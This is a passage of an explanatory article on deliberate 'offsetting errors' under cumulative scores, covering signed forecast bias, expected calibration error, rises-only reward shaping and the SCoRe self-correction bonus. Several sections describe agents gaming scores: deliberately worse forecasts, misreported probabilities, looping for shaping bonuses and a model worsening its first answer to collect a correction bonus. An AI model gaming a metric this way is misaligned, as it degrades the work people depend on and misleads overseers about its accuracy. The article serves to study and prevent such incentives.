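# AI agents that make deliberate errors to offset earlier ones in a cumulative score

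## What is an offsetting error, and how does it differ from a correction?

An offsetting error is an output that an agent gives because it cancels an earlier error in the agent's score, even though the agent has reason to think it is worse for the current task. The agent can be a person, an office or a computer program, as long as somebody judges its outputs together. Economic forecasters and warehouse planners have kept such scores for decades. Developers now also apply them to AI agents, which are programs that work through long series of steps with little supervision. Under some of these scores, a second mistake in the opposite direction makes up for the first.

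Suppose an agent forecasts daily demand for a product. Its operator subtracts actual demand from each forecast and scores the agent by how close the average of these signed errors is to zero. On day one, the agent forecasts 10 units too many. On day two, its best estimate is 100. If it reports 100, it can expect a total error of +10 over the two days, or +5 per day. If it reports 90, it makes a worse forecast but gets a better score, because the expected shortfall of 10 brings the expected total error to zero.

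The advantage remains when demand is somewhat uncertain. Suppose demand on day two will be either 95 or 105, with equal probability. A report of 100 produces a final score of 7.5 or 2.5, which averages 5, while a report of 90 produces 2.5 in both cases. But reporting 90 instead of 100 doubles the average miss on day two from 5 units to 10, which hurts whoever stocks the shelves by that forecast.

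The *record* is the sequence of past outputs and results used to score an agent. In the example, it consists of one forecast and one sales figure, which give an error of +10. A *history-dependent incentive* exists when the best-scoring next action depends on the record but the task does not. The agent's day-one forecast does not affect demand on day two, but the best-scoring report for day two is 90 if the day-one error was +10, 100 if it was zero, and 110 if it was −10.

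Real organisations compute this kind of average. *A Critical Look at Measuring and Calculating Forecast Bias* (2021), a trade article, describes a demand planner's method of subtracting actual from forecast units for each product and location, then summing the signed differences across the group. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) uses an average signed error to check whether its economic forecasts run too high or too low. For its two-year forecasts of consumer price inflation between 1981 and 2021, the average error was 0.1 percentage points, while the average size of an error, ignoring sign, was 0.7. CBO (2023) warned that a small average can come from large overestimates and large underestimates that mostly cancel. This can happen over four decades without anyone intending it, so a low average is not evidence of manipulation. CBO judges accuracy with other measures, in which errors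 of opposite sign do not cancel.

### Repair, learning and risk-taking

A correction fixes the earlier mistake itself. The agent might withdraw its day-one forecast before the warehouse places its order, or have the ten surplus units sent back. An offsetting error leaves the surplus in place and makes a shortage likely the next day.

Whether an output is an offsetting error or a correction depends on the task. If unsold units keep overnight and the agent must decide how many to order, 90 is the right answer on day two, because the ten units left over and the ninety ordered make a hundred. If the product is fresh bread, the surplus is worthless by morning and an order of 90 is a mistake. Telling the two apart therefore requires knowing whether the earlier result changed the task or only the score.

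A correction can also lower the next forecast. Exponential smoothing, a common forecasting method that Gerbing's *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting* describes as self-adjusting, moves each new forecast part of the way towards the latest actual value. If the last forecast was 110, demand was 100 and the method gives the new error a weight of 0.3, the next forecast is 107. The forecaster lowers the number because the lower number is more likely to be right. In the demand example, the best estimate of 100 already reflects what was learned from day one, so lowering the forecast further to 90 makes it worse. What a forecaster learns about demand still applies on day three, whereas an agent that offsets goes back to forecasting 100 as soon as its total error reaches zero.

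An offsetting error and a correction can look identical from outside. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) considers a forecaster of yes-or-no events, coded 1 and 0, whose score, like the demand agent's, is the gap between its average forecast and the average outcome. The paper derives a rule that uses only the accumulated error to choose each forecast, so as to push that error back towards zero. In practice the rule repeats the previous outcome, as would a forecaster who believed that tomorrow will resemble today. The derivation doesn't assume any such resemblance, and the gap after $T$ forecasts is never more than $1/T$.

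If the outcomes run 1, 0, 1, 0, the rule of Perdomo and Recht, which starts at 0, forecasts 0, 1, 0, 1. Every forecast is as wrong as it can be, but the score is perfect because the forecasts and the outcomes both average one half. A forecaster that was learning would eventually notice the alternation. Strictly speaking, the rule commits no offsetting errors, because it makes no estimate of the next outcome and so has no better forecast to pass over. But it shows how little information about the world an agent needs to do well on this kind of score.

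Taking more risk when behind is the last behavior that resembles an offsetting error. Suppose a player trails by 10 points with one round left and the leader has finished. A safe move gains 5 points for certain, which is not enough to win. A risky move gains 12 points one time in five and otherwise loses 5. It loses 1.6 points on average, but it is the only way to win. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) proves a general version for a two-player race with a single prize. Even when the risky move makes less progress on average than the safe one, only the player who is behind takes it, up to the point of dropping out. Language models sometimes did something similar in the slot-machine games of *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), raising their bets sharply and giving the need to recover a loss as a reason.

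Here too the best move depends on the record. But the player who is behind relies on luck to get a result that would be good for any player, such as 12 points. The demand agent doesn't need luck. Even if demand on day two were certain to be exactly 100, reporting 90 would still improve its cumulative score, because the error would offset the earlier one.

### Scores for a step and scores for a record

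Many scores don't reward the demand agent for offsetting an earlier error. Suppose the operator averages the size of each day's error, ignoring its sign. Day one's error counts as 10 whatever happens next. With demand at 95 or 105, a report of 100 is off by 5 on day two and a report of 90 is off by 10 on average, so the two-day averages are 7.5 and 10. The better forecast now gets the better score. This is a per-step score, which marks each output separately and then only adds up or averages the marks. The next section gives the general condition that separates per-step scores from netted ones.

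Forecasts often take the form of probabilities, and there a per-step score needs one more property. A *proper scoring rule* is a per-forecast score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its real probability. The standard example is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, where lower is better. If a forecaster believes that rain has a probability of 0.7 and reports $r$, its expected score for the day is

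$$0.7\,(1-r)^2 + 0.3\,r^2 = 0.21 + (r-0.7)^2.$$

The honest report of 0.7 gives 0.21, the lowest value available. A report of 0.9 gives 0.25, and so does 0.5.

Not every per-step score is proper. Suppose the operator drops the square and penalizes the plain difference between forecast and outcome. If an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, reporting 0.7 brings an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 brings only 0.30, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating. This defect is unrelated to offsetting, because the forecaster would exaggerate as much on the first day as on the hundredth, whatever its record.

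*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events given 70% happen 70% of the time. It is a property of a record of forecasts, so a single forecast cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. Calibration also differs from accuracy. In a town where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% and one who correctly says 0% or 100% each day are both perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has a score of 0. The Brier score reflects both calibration and accuracy. As *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) notes, any strictly proper rule (one under which only an honest report gets the best expected score) penalises systematic bias and lack of precision separately, so an analyst can work out how much of a bad score comes from poor calibration.

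Evaluators who want to measure calibration alone usually turn to the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) describes as the most widely used measure of miscalibration. ECE is the average gap between each stated probability and the frequency observed when it was stated, weighted by how often it was stated. In the notation of Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*,

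$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{p} \frac{n_p}{T}\,\bigl|\hat p - p\bigr|,$$

where $T$ is the number of forecasts, $n_p$ is the number of times the forecaster said $p$, and $\hat p$ is the share of those times on which the event happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on ten days and a 20% chance on another ten, and it rains on six of the first ten and two of the second. The 70% group has a gap of 0.1 and the 20% group has none. Each group makes up half of the record, so the ECE is 0.05. Theoretical papers often leave out the division by $T$, as *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) does with its cumulative calibration error. The same record then has an error of 1, because the 70% group had one fewer rainy day than forecast.

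An honest forecaster can easily get six rainy days where it expected seven. The shortfall stays in its record, much like the +10 in the demand agent's, and later forecasts can change it. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) warn that measures with this weakness give forecasters a reason to make "deliberately biased predictions", and ECE is one such measure.

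### What has to be in place

An agent can offset its errors systematically only if the score rewards this behaviour and the agent knows or infers enough of its record to act on it. Sometimes the sign of the accumulated error is enough, as in the rule of Perdomo and Recht. An agent can work out that sign if it sees yesterday's sales figures or if its operator shows it a running score.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a formal counterpart, the "response incentive". A variable has one if every optimal way of deciding responds to it. This is possible only if information about the variable can reach the decision and the agent has a reason to use it. Let the variable be the error on day one, with the best estimate for day two already settled at 100. If the operator averages the sizes of the errors, the agent may see the +10 but gains nothing by responding to it.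 If the operator nets the errors but withholds all results until the end, the agent has a reason to respond but can't see the error. Only a netted score with a visible record meets both requirements. The framework covers a single decision, which is enough for day two but not, on its own, for a year of forecasts.

Even when an offsetting error would improve the score, the agent may not make it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three claims that people tend to conflate when they talk about incentives. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the score, *revealed* if the learner would pick the behaviour up given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. In one of the paper's tests, a deliberately poor prediction made later targets easier to predict. (This was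 not an offsetting error, because its benefit came later.) Learners did not adopt this behaviour under ordinary training. They often did when an outer loop was added that repeatedly replaced the worst-performing learners with copies of the best, although the measure of performance had not changed. The term "history-dependent incentive", as defined above, refers only to an incentive's presence, which anyone can check with arithmetic from the score and the record.

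For the same reason, one can study the incentive without assuming that the agent intends anything. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) argues more generally that incentive analysis can predict behaviour, though imperfectly, without any knowledge of how the agent works inside. The analysis assumes that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it. Experiments are needed to test whether AI systems behave as predicted.

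The definition of an offsetting error also requires that the agent give the output *because* it cancels an earlier error. Intention in AI systems is contested, but *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a test that does not require looking inside the system. An agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for it were that outcome guaranteed under the other action. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway.

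For the demand agent, the test is to guarantee a total error of zero even if it reports 100. If the agent then has no preference between reporting 90 and 100, it was reporting 90 to cancel the earlier error. An agent that reported 90 because it had misread the sales data would still prefer 90.

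## When does a cumulative score reward a worse next step?

The demand agent gains from a bad forecast on day two only because of its error on day one. To check whether another score has this property, hold the record fixed and compare the total after a good next step with the total after a bad one. Write the score as a function $M$ of all the step results, with higher values better, and let $H$ stand for the record so far. If one step remains, the comparison is

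$$\Delta(H) = M(H,\text{good}) - M(H,\text{bad}).$$

For the demand agent, $M$ is minus the size of the average signed error. If demand on day two is certain to be 100, then 100 is the good report and 90 a bad one. In that case $\Delta$ is −5 after a day-one error of +10 and +5 after a day-one error of zero, although the day-two task is the same. Reporting 90 scores better only if the day-one surplus is more than 5 units. With a smaller surplus, it leaves the total error further below zero than reporting 100 would leave it above.

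An offsetting error raises the score only if the agent's record reverses the sign of $\Delta$. Sometimes the record changes only its size. Suppose an evaluator halves the value of all later tasks each time the agent fails one. A right answer to the last task is then worth 1 point to an agent with a clean record and 0.5 to an agent with one failure. If finding that answer takes effort equivalent to losing 0.7 points, the agent will try with a clean record but not after a failure. The right answer still scores better in both cases, and an agent that could give it without effort would do so.

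With several steps left, the comparison has to include what the agent can do afterwards. $\Delta$ is then the difference between the best expected total the agent can reach after the good step and the best it can reach after the bad one.

### Sums with fixed weights

An additive score is a sum of separate scores, one per step, with weights fixed in advance. If $x_s$ is the score for step $s$ and $w_s$ its weight, then $M = \sum_s w_s x_s$. For a choice at step $t$, every other term is the same on both sides of the comparison, which leaves

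$$\Delta(H) = w_t\,(x_{\text{good}} - x_{\text{bad}}).$$

The record no longer appears in $\Delta$, so $\Delta$ is positive after every possible history as long as the weight is positive and the per-step score ranks the good output above the bad one.

The cancellation depends on three assumptions, one of which is that nothing carries over between tasks. If an agent has an hour for two tasks, it may do best to neglect the current one and save time for the other. Its past then matters because it determines how much time is left, which is a real feature of the agent's situation.

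Another assumption is that the agent cannot stop early. Suppose the score is the share of attempted tasks that the agent got right, the agent may quit at any time, and it has a 60% chance of getting the next task right. If it has three right out of four, its score is 0.75, and another attempt would lower the expected score to 3.6/5, or 0.72, so it should quit. If it has one right out of four, another attempt would raise the score from 0.25 to an expected 0.32, so it should continue. Whether the agent should attempt the same task therefore depends on its earlier results. If the evaluator fixes the number of tasks and counts skipped ones as wrong, the score is additive again and quitting no longer helps.

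The weights must also not depend on results. Suppose each failure doubles the value of every later task, perhaps because the evaluator wants to reward recovery. With three one-point tasks left, an agent earns 3 points if it gets them all right, but 4 if it fails the first and gets the other two right.

This last score rewards failure, but it does so whatever the agent's record. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, explain why. They start from the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty and add a requirement that they call memorylessness: the past never changes how two possible futures rank. They prove that the value of a step $t$ followed by a continuation $\tau$ must then have the form

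$$u(t\cdot\tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau), \qquad m(t) > 0.$$

Each step contributes a reward $r$ and a multiplier $m$ on everything after it. Because the multiplier is positive, it can change the size of the differences in value between futures but not their order. The evaluator who halves later credit after a failure uses a multiplier of 0.5, and the one who doubles it uses 2. Neither makes the agent's incentives depend on earlier steps, but doubling still makes an error worthwhile. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that a stronger axiom, additivity, requires every multiplier to equal 1, so the score is a plain sum of the rewards.

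Many common scores are not additive. Expected calibration error, for example, is not additive because forecasts that are too high offset forecasts that are too low within each group. Ratios and pass marks usually are not additive either.

### Running averages

A running average might seem to break the rule for sums, because one mistake lowers every later average. Suppose an agent receives its average result so far as a reward at every step. Its total over $T$ steps is

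$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}x_s \;=\; \sum_{s=1}^{T}x_s\left(\frac{1}{s}+\frac{1}{s+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{T}\right).$$

The right-hand side is an additive score. Step $s$ enters every average from step $s$ onwards, so its weight is $1/s + 1/(s+1) + \dots + 1/T$. For four steps, the weights are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. An agent that gets the first answer wrong and the next three right sees averages of 0, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. These add up to 1.92, which is also the sum of the last three weights.

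No error can raise this total, but the first answer counts more than eight times as much as the last. If the effort of getting an answer right offsets 0.3 points, an agent would do the first three tasks and skip the fourth, however the earlier ones had gone. The weights also distort comparisons between agents. An agent that gets the first two answers right and the last two wrong scores 3.17, while one that does the reverse scores 0.83. Someone who only wants to know how many answers were right should average once, at the end.

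### Paying only for improvement

An evaluator who wants to encourage progress might reward each rise in a moving average and ignore the falls. If the average covers the last two answers, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, an agent that gives six right answers keeps its average at 1 and scores 0 points. An agent that answers right, right, wrong, wrong, right, right has averages of 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so it scores 1 point for the two rises of 0.5.

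After two right answers, then, a wrong third answer is the better choice because it lowers the agent's average, and the agent is rewarded for raising it again. The agent can earn a full point over the rest of the run after a wrong third answer, but at most half a point after a right one. The error is deliberate, but it doesn't offset an earlier error because the agent hasn't made one.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998, quoted in Klassen's 2016 *Policy invariance under reward transformations*) ran into the same problem when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

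*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested a rises-only bonus, which rewarded every reduction in straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize moving away. The agents saw only a small area around themselves and had to reach the goal through a single gap in a wall or a line of lava. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118 each time. Repeated indefinitely, with later rewards discounted by 1% per action, the loop is worth about 2.0, comparable to the return from reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned either task, and nearly all of their test runs contained loops.

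The remedy is to subtract the falls. In the six-answer example, the run with two wrong answers then earns two rises of 0.5 minus two falls of 0.5, which is zero, the same as six right answers. In general, if $a_t$ is the average at step $t$, then

$$(a_3-a_2)+(a_4-a_3)+(a_5-a_4)+(a_6-a_5) = a_6-a_2.$$

Every average in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Such a sum is said to telescope. A dip in the average followed by a recovery adds nothing to it.

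Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule for reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learning agent. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives an extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

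where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards one step later. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. They also proved that any other kind of added reward may change it, unless the designer knows more about the task.

In a small version of the bicycle problem from Klassen's slides, the agent loses 1 point per move and gains 100 for arriving. If every move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, a move forward gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the agent can gain a point per round trip forever without arriving. If the bonus instead comes from potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road, the move back loses an extra 3 points. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it would with no bonus. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes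 that individual moves around a loop may still earn a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also trained agents on the same straight-line distance in its potential-based form. After training, the agents succeeded 97% of the time on the wall task and 61% on the lava task, although in three of the ten lava runs the agent never learned. The lava results also show that a bonus that would not mislead a fully trained agent can mislead one that is still learning, which the theorem does not rule out. The potential was zero wherever an episode ended, so an agent halfway to the goal earned a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for a step forward. Dying gave no overall advantage, since the discounted bonuses for a whole episode came to the same total whether it ended in lava or at the goal. Yet in the first 500,000 steps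 of training with the wider field of view, agents died in 53% of episodes, compared with 22.5% without the bonus.

### Who sets the starting value?

Telescoping leaves only the first and last values. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that the first value is harmless because the agent's policy doesn't affect the initial state. In the six-answer example, however, the agent's first two answers set the starting average. An agent that gets those two wrong and the other four right therefore earns 1 point, even when falls in the average are counted, while an agent that gets all six right earns 0. The evaluator can prevent this by starting from a fixed value. The two middle answers would still not affect the sum, so the evaluator should add the differences to a score that marks every answer, as reward shaping does.

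*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes SCoRe, a method in which a model answers the same question twice. If the two answers score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the second earns a bonus of $\alpha(r_2-r_1)$, where $\alpha$ is ideally larger than 1. A model that changes a right answer to a wrong one therefore receives a heavy penalty. But because the model also writes the first answer, it can increase the bonus by making that answer worse.

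Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, give the total reward as $r_1+r_2+10(r_2-r_1)$, or $11r_2-9r_1$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the first and second answers. A wrong answer followed by a right one scores 11, while two right answers score 2. They warn that rewarding a model for fixing a flawed first answer may lead it to make that answer worse, and say they saw this exploit in their own codebase, though not in the runs they report. The models they trained with SCoRe became more accurate on first answers. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive was present but those models did not pursue it.

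The reward Abbasloo and Cheng designed for their method limits how much a model can gain by recovering from a wrong first answer. The model answers, argues against its answer and then gives a final one. A right first answer earns 1 point. A right final answer also earns 1 point, or 2 if both the first answer and the argument against it were wrong. If a model got its first answer wrong on purpose, it would lose 1 point and could gain at most 1 extra point for its final answer.

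### How a learning agent can find the offset

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The standard methods maximise an expected sum of rewards and choose each action from the current state alone. If the demand agent's state on day two contains no information about day one, the agent cannot offset the first day's error, because it must make the same report after an error of +10 as after −10. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) notes that an agent that overlooks how rewards depend on history will act sub-optimally. Someone who wants a high score would therefore add information about the past to the state.

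*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method for maximising any function $f$ of the step results. At each step, the agent receives the change in $f$ as its reward, so the rewards add up to the final value of $f$. The agent's state also includes enough information about past results to compute the next change. This is the largest result so far if $f$ is the maximum, or the running total and the number of steps if $f$ is the mean.

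The recipe produces offsetting when applied to the demand agent. Let $f$ be minus the absolute value of the total signed error. The summary is then the total error so far, and each day's reward is the decrease in its absolute value. If the total is +10 and demand is certain to be 100, reporting 100 earns 0 and reporting 90 earns 10. The agent sees the total and is rewarded immediately for cancelling it, so an ordinary learning algorithm can learn to offset errors.

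Telescoping removed a bad incentive in the moving-average example, but it preserves one here because the end value is different. A telescoping sum keeps any incentive its end value creates. The demand agent's end value is the netted error, so the agent can still gain by offsetting an earlier error with a new one.

Nägele and colleagues illustrate the need for a summary with a two-step problem whose score is the lower of two results. The first result is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a safe action that yields 0 and a risky one that yields 1 nine times in ten and −2 otherwise. After a first result of 1, the expected score is 0.7 with the risky action and 0 with the safe one. After −1, it is −1.1 with the risky action and −1 with the safe one, so the agent should choose the safe action, even though the risky one has the better average result. An agent that follows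 this rule scores −0.15 on average. An earlier learning method that ignored the record always chose the safe action and scored −0.5, and always choosing the risky action would have scored −0.2.

The sign of $\Delta$ reverses in this problem too, if "good" means the action with the better average result. But the agent is only choosing how much risk to take. A result that is certain to be worse can never raise the lower of two numbers, so this score never rewards an action that guarantees one.

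A designer may also want an agent's choices to depend on its record. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) describes an agent with two objectives whose score is the smaller of its two totals, which makes it treat both objectives fairly. The agent first receives 4 points on one objective, chosen at random, and none on the other. It can then add 4 points to either. An agent that knows which objective is behind always ends with a score of 4, while one that doesn't know picks the wrong objective half the time and averages 2.

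As Vamplew and Foale point out, such an agent must keep receiving its rewards, or at least estimates of them, after training ends, because its choices depend on the running totals. An ordinary agent with a fixed policy doesn't need them. Estimates may not be good enough. In the two-objective example, a model that predicts the average reward would predict 2 points on each objective every time, so the agent would be guessing again. If another option always gave 3 points on each objective, an agent without access to its real rewards should take it.

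The designer does not have to supply the summary of the record. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* presents algorithms that let an agent learn what to add to its state, even if it starts with no knowledge of how its rewards depend on the past. If a language model's input includes the log of its run, the model already has access to its earlier outputs and often their results.

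## Why does calibration error reward deliberate misreporting?

Expected calibration error nets errors much as the demand agent's score does, except that it keeps a separate tally for each stated probability. Write $x_t$ for the outcome of event $t$, coded 1 or 0, and $p_t$ for its forecast. Multiplying out the formula given earlier turns it into

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_p |B_p|,\qquad B_p=\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}(x_t-p).$$

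The balance $B_p$ is the number of events that happened when the forecaster said $p$, minus the number $p$ implied. In the earlier example of ten 70% forecasts and six rainy days, the balance is −1. Another 70% forecast changes it by +0.3 if the event happens and by −0.7 if it doesn't. The formula drops the sign only after summing the whole group. A forecaster that can foresee an outcome can therefore choose which balance to change, and in which direction.

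A small version of a construction by Haghtalab and colleagues shows how much a forecaster can gain by misreporting. There are two blocks of three events. Each block contains a fair coin flip, an event that certainly won't happen and an event that certainly will. The forecaster knows these probabilities in advance. Both flips come up 1.

| | Flip | Certain 0 | Certain 1 | Flip | Certain 0 | Certain 1 |
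|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest forecast | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Offsetting forecast | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The honest forecaster said 0.5 twice and the event happened both times, so that group has a balance of +1. The balance in its other groups is 0, so its ECE is 1/6. The offsetting forecaster said 0.5 four times and the event happened twice, which gives it an ECE of 0. But the offsetting forecaster has the worse Brier score. It has four squared errors of 0.25, for a score of 1/6, while the honest forecaster has only two, for a score of 1/12.

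The best-scoring forecast for a certain 0 depends on the flip before it. Suppose the record ended after the first block. If the flip was 1, saying 0.5 on the certain 0 brings the ECE to 0, while saying 0 leaves it at 1/6. If the flip was 0, the forecaster should say 0 on the certain 0 and 0.5 on the certain 1, because saying 0.5 on the certain 0 would raise the lowest ECE it can still reach from 0 to 1/6. The second event is equally certain in both cases, so the incentive to misreport it depends on the history, and $\Delta$ changes sign with the flip.

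The misreporting forecaster guarantees itself an ECE of 0 by picking, after each flip, a certain event that cancels it. An honest forecaster gets 0 only when the two flips differ, so its expected ECE is 1/12. However the coins land, the Brier score is 1/6 for the misreporting forecaster and 1/12 for the honest one.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses a standard decomposition of the Brier score into a calibration part, the weighted average of the squared gaps, and a refinement part, the average variance of the outcomes within each group. The honest forecaster's score of 1/12 comes entirely from calibration, because both of its 0.5 events happened and no group contains mixed outcomes. The offsetting forecaster's score of 1/6 comes entirely from refinement, because it corrected the average of its 0.5 group by adding events that were nothing like coin flips.

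The honest forecaster's ECE shrinks as the record gets longer but does not reach zero. With 300 events, 100 of them coin flips, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about 4, so the expected ECE is about 0.013. With 30,000 events, it is about 0.0013. The offsetting forecaster has an ECE of 0 in both cases, and its Brier score is still twice the honest forecaster's.

The forecaster can also reach a perfect ECE with fewer false forecasts, and so lose less accuracy, if the certain events come late. Gokul and colleagues rearrange the example so that all the flips come first, followed by all the certain 0s and then all the certain 1s. The forecaster can now wait until the errors from the flips have partly cancelled out, then misreport only enough to remove the rest. In the 300-event record, that takes about eight false forecasts on average, which raise the Brier score from 0.083 to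 about 0.090 instead of 0.167.

### Lower error without any record

Forecasters can also improve their calibration error without seeing any results, an objection philosophers of science had made by 1985. Suppose a doctor assigns twenty patients twenty different risks of relapse, averaging 30%. Each forecast forms a group of one, so a 20% forecast has a gap of either 0.2 or 0.8. If the doctor instead forecasts 30% for everyone, the gap will be small, because about six of the twenty patients will relapse. Over a short run, a calibration score is therefore improper, because it rewards the forecaster for ignoring what it knows about each case and reporting the more predictable frequency of a larger class.

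By the same line of argument, measuring calibration over a long run does not fix the score. Anyone with coherent beliefs is almost certain that their own forecasts will be calibrated in the long run, so long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster's opinions to another's.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, study misreporting in the batch problem, where the forecaster makes all its forecasts before seeing any outcomes. In their example, every event has a different probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups equal forecasts together, but an honest forecaster almost never gives the same forecast twice. Each group therefore has one member, and the ECE is at least 1/3 no matter how many events there are. A forecaster that always says 0.5 has an ECE of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of events.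 Even a forecaster that always says slightly more than 0.5, and is therefore miscalibrated, has a lower ECE than the honest one.

The constant forecast never does worse than the forecasts it replaces, if it equals their average $\bar p$. Replacing every forecast with $\bar p$ leaves the sum of the errors unchanged, so the new ECE is

$$\frac1T\Bigl|\sum_t (x_t-\bar p)\Bigr|=\frac1T\Bigl|\sum_p B_p\Bigr|\le\frac1T\sum_p|B_p|.$$

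Merging all the groups lets their balances cancel. The inequality holds for every possible set of outcomes, not only on average. Hartline and colleagues prove that it also holds for the other calibration measures then in use, including those designed to avoid ECE's sharp division into groups.

The forecaster has no earlier error to cancel here, so this is not offsetting. The six events show that merging groups and reacting to the flips are separate tricks. A forecaster that said 0.5 on all six would have an ECE of 1/6, the same as the honest forecaster's, and a Brier score of 1/4. Merging groups therefore gains nothing in that example, while reacting to the flips brings the ECE to zero. Withholding results until the end would stop the second forecaster but not the doctor.

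### How many measures have the defect?

Haghtalab and colleagues define a *truthfulness gap* to compare calibration measures. They consider a forecaster that knows the true probability of each next event, given what has happened so far. A measure has an $\alpha$–$\beta$ gap if, for some process generating the events, honestly reporting these probabilities gives an expected error of at least $\beta$, while another strategy gives $\alpha$ or less.

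The definition needs two more properties, because a measure that always returned zero would have no gap but would be useless. A measure is *complete* if its error goes to zero for calibrated forecasts as data grow, and *sound* if its error does not go to zero for miscalibrated ones. Haghtalab and colleagues test both properties on repeated flips of a coin with a fixed bias. They also require the measure to accept perfect yes-or-no forecasts and reject perfectly wrong ones.

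The table includes the division by $T$ that their figures omit. Each row gives the gap in their example for that measure.

| Measure | What it computes | Error a strategic forecaster can reach | Honest forecaster's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Average gap for each exact forecast value | 0 | At least a constant |
| Maximum swap regret | Largest loss, over bounded proper scoring rules, from not having relabelled each forecast value in hindsight | 0 | At least a constant |
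| Smooth calibration error | Gap when nearby forecasts count almost as one group | 0 | Order $1/\sqrt T$ |
| Distance from calibration | Smallest average change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated | 0 | Order $1/\sqrt T$ |
| Interval calibration error | Gap within ranges of forecasts, plus a penalty for wide ranges | 0 | Order $1/\sqrt T$ |
| Laplace-kernel calibration error | A variant of the smooth error with a different way of weighting forecasts | 0 | Order $1/\sqrt T$ |
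| U-calibration error | Largest loss, over bounded proper scoring rules, relative to the best constant forecast | Order $1/T$ | Order $1/\sqrt T$ |
| Proper scoring rules | Average score per forecast | No gap | Lowest possible |

All of the measures are sound, and all except the last are complete. Proper scoring rules are not complete because honest forecasts of a fair coin have a Brier score of 0.25 no matter how many flips are forecast.

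The constant in the first row comes from giving each coin in the block example a slightly different bias, between 1/4 and 3/4. An honest forecaster then never repeats a coin forecast. A third of its forecasts miss by at least 1/4, so its ECE is always at least 1/12. The strategic forecaster says 0.5 for every coin and offsets each coin's error by misreporting the next suitable certain event. If the biases average one half, most of this gain comes from giving every coin the same forecast, which alone would reduce the error to order $1/\sqrt T$, and the offsetting removes the rest.

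U-calibration seems better protected, because it measures how well people could have acted on the forecasts. Suppose there are 400 coin flips followed by 400 certain 1s, and a gambler bets one unit on 1 whenever the forecast is above 50% and stays out at exactly 50%. If 210 flips come up 1, an honest forecast of 50% on each flip makes the gambler miss a total profit of 20 units, which a constant forecast of 1 would have captured by luck. Haghtalab and colleagues' strategic forecaster says 5/8 on every flip, already planning to offset the errors later. In this example, it ends the first half with a balance of −40, then keeps saying 5/8 for about 107 certain events, until the balance is close to zero, and says 1 from then on.

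These examples rely on events that the forecaster is sure about. For the smooth calibration error, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a gap exists without them. Take any list of independent events whose probabilities all stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. The honest forecaster's error is at least of order $1/\sqrt T$, and another forecaster can get it down to order $(\log T)^{3/2}/T$. The smooth error is

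$$\mathrm{smCE}=\frac1T\,\sup_f\sum_t f(p_t)\,(x_t-p_t),$$

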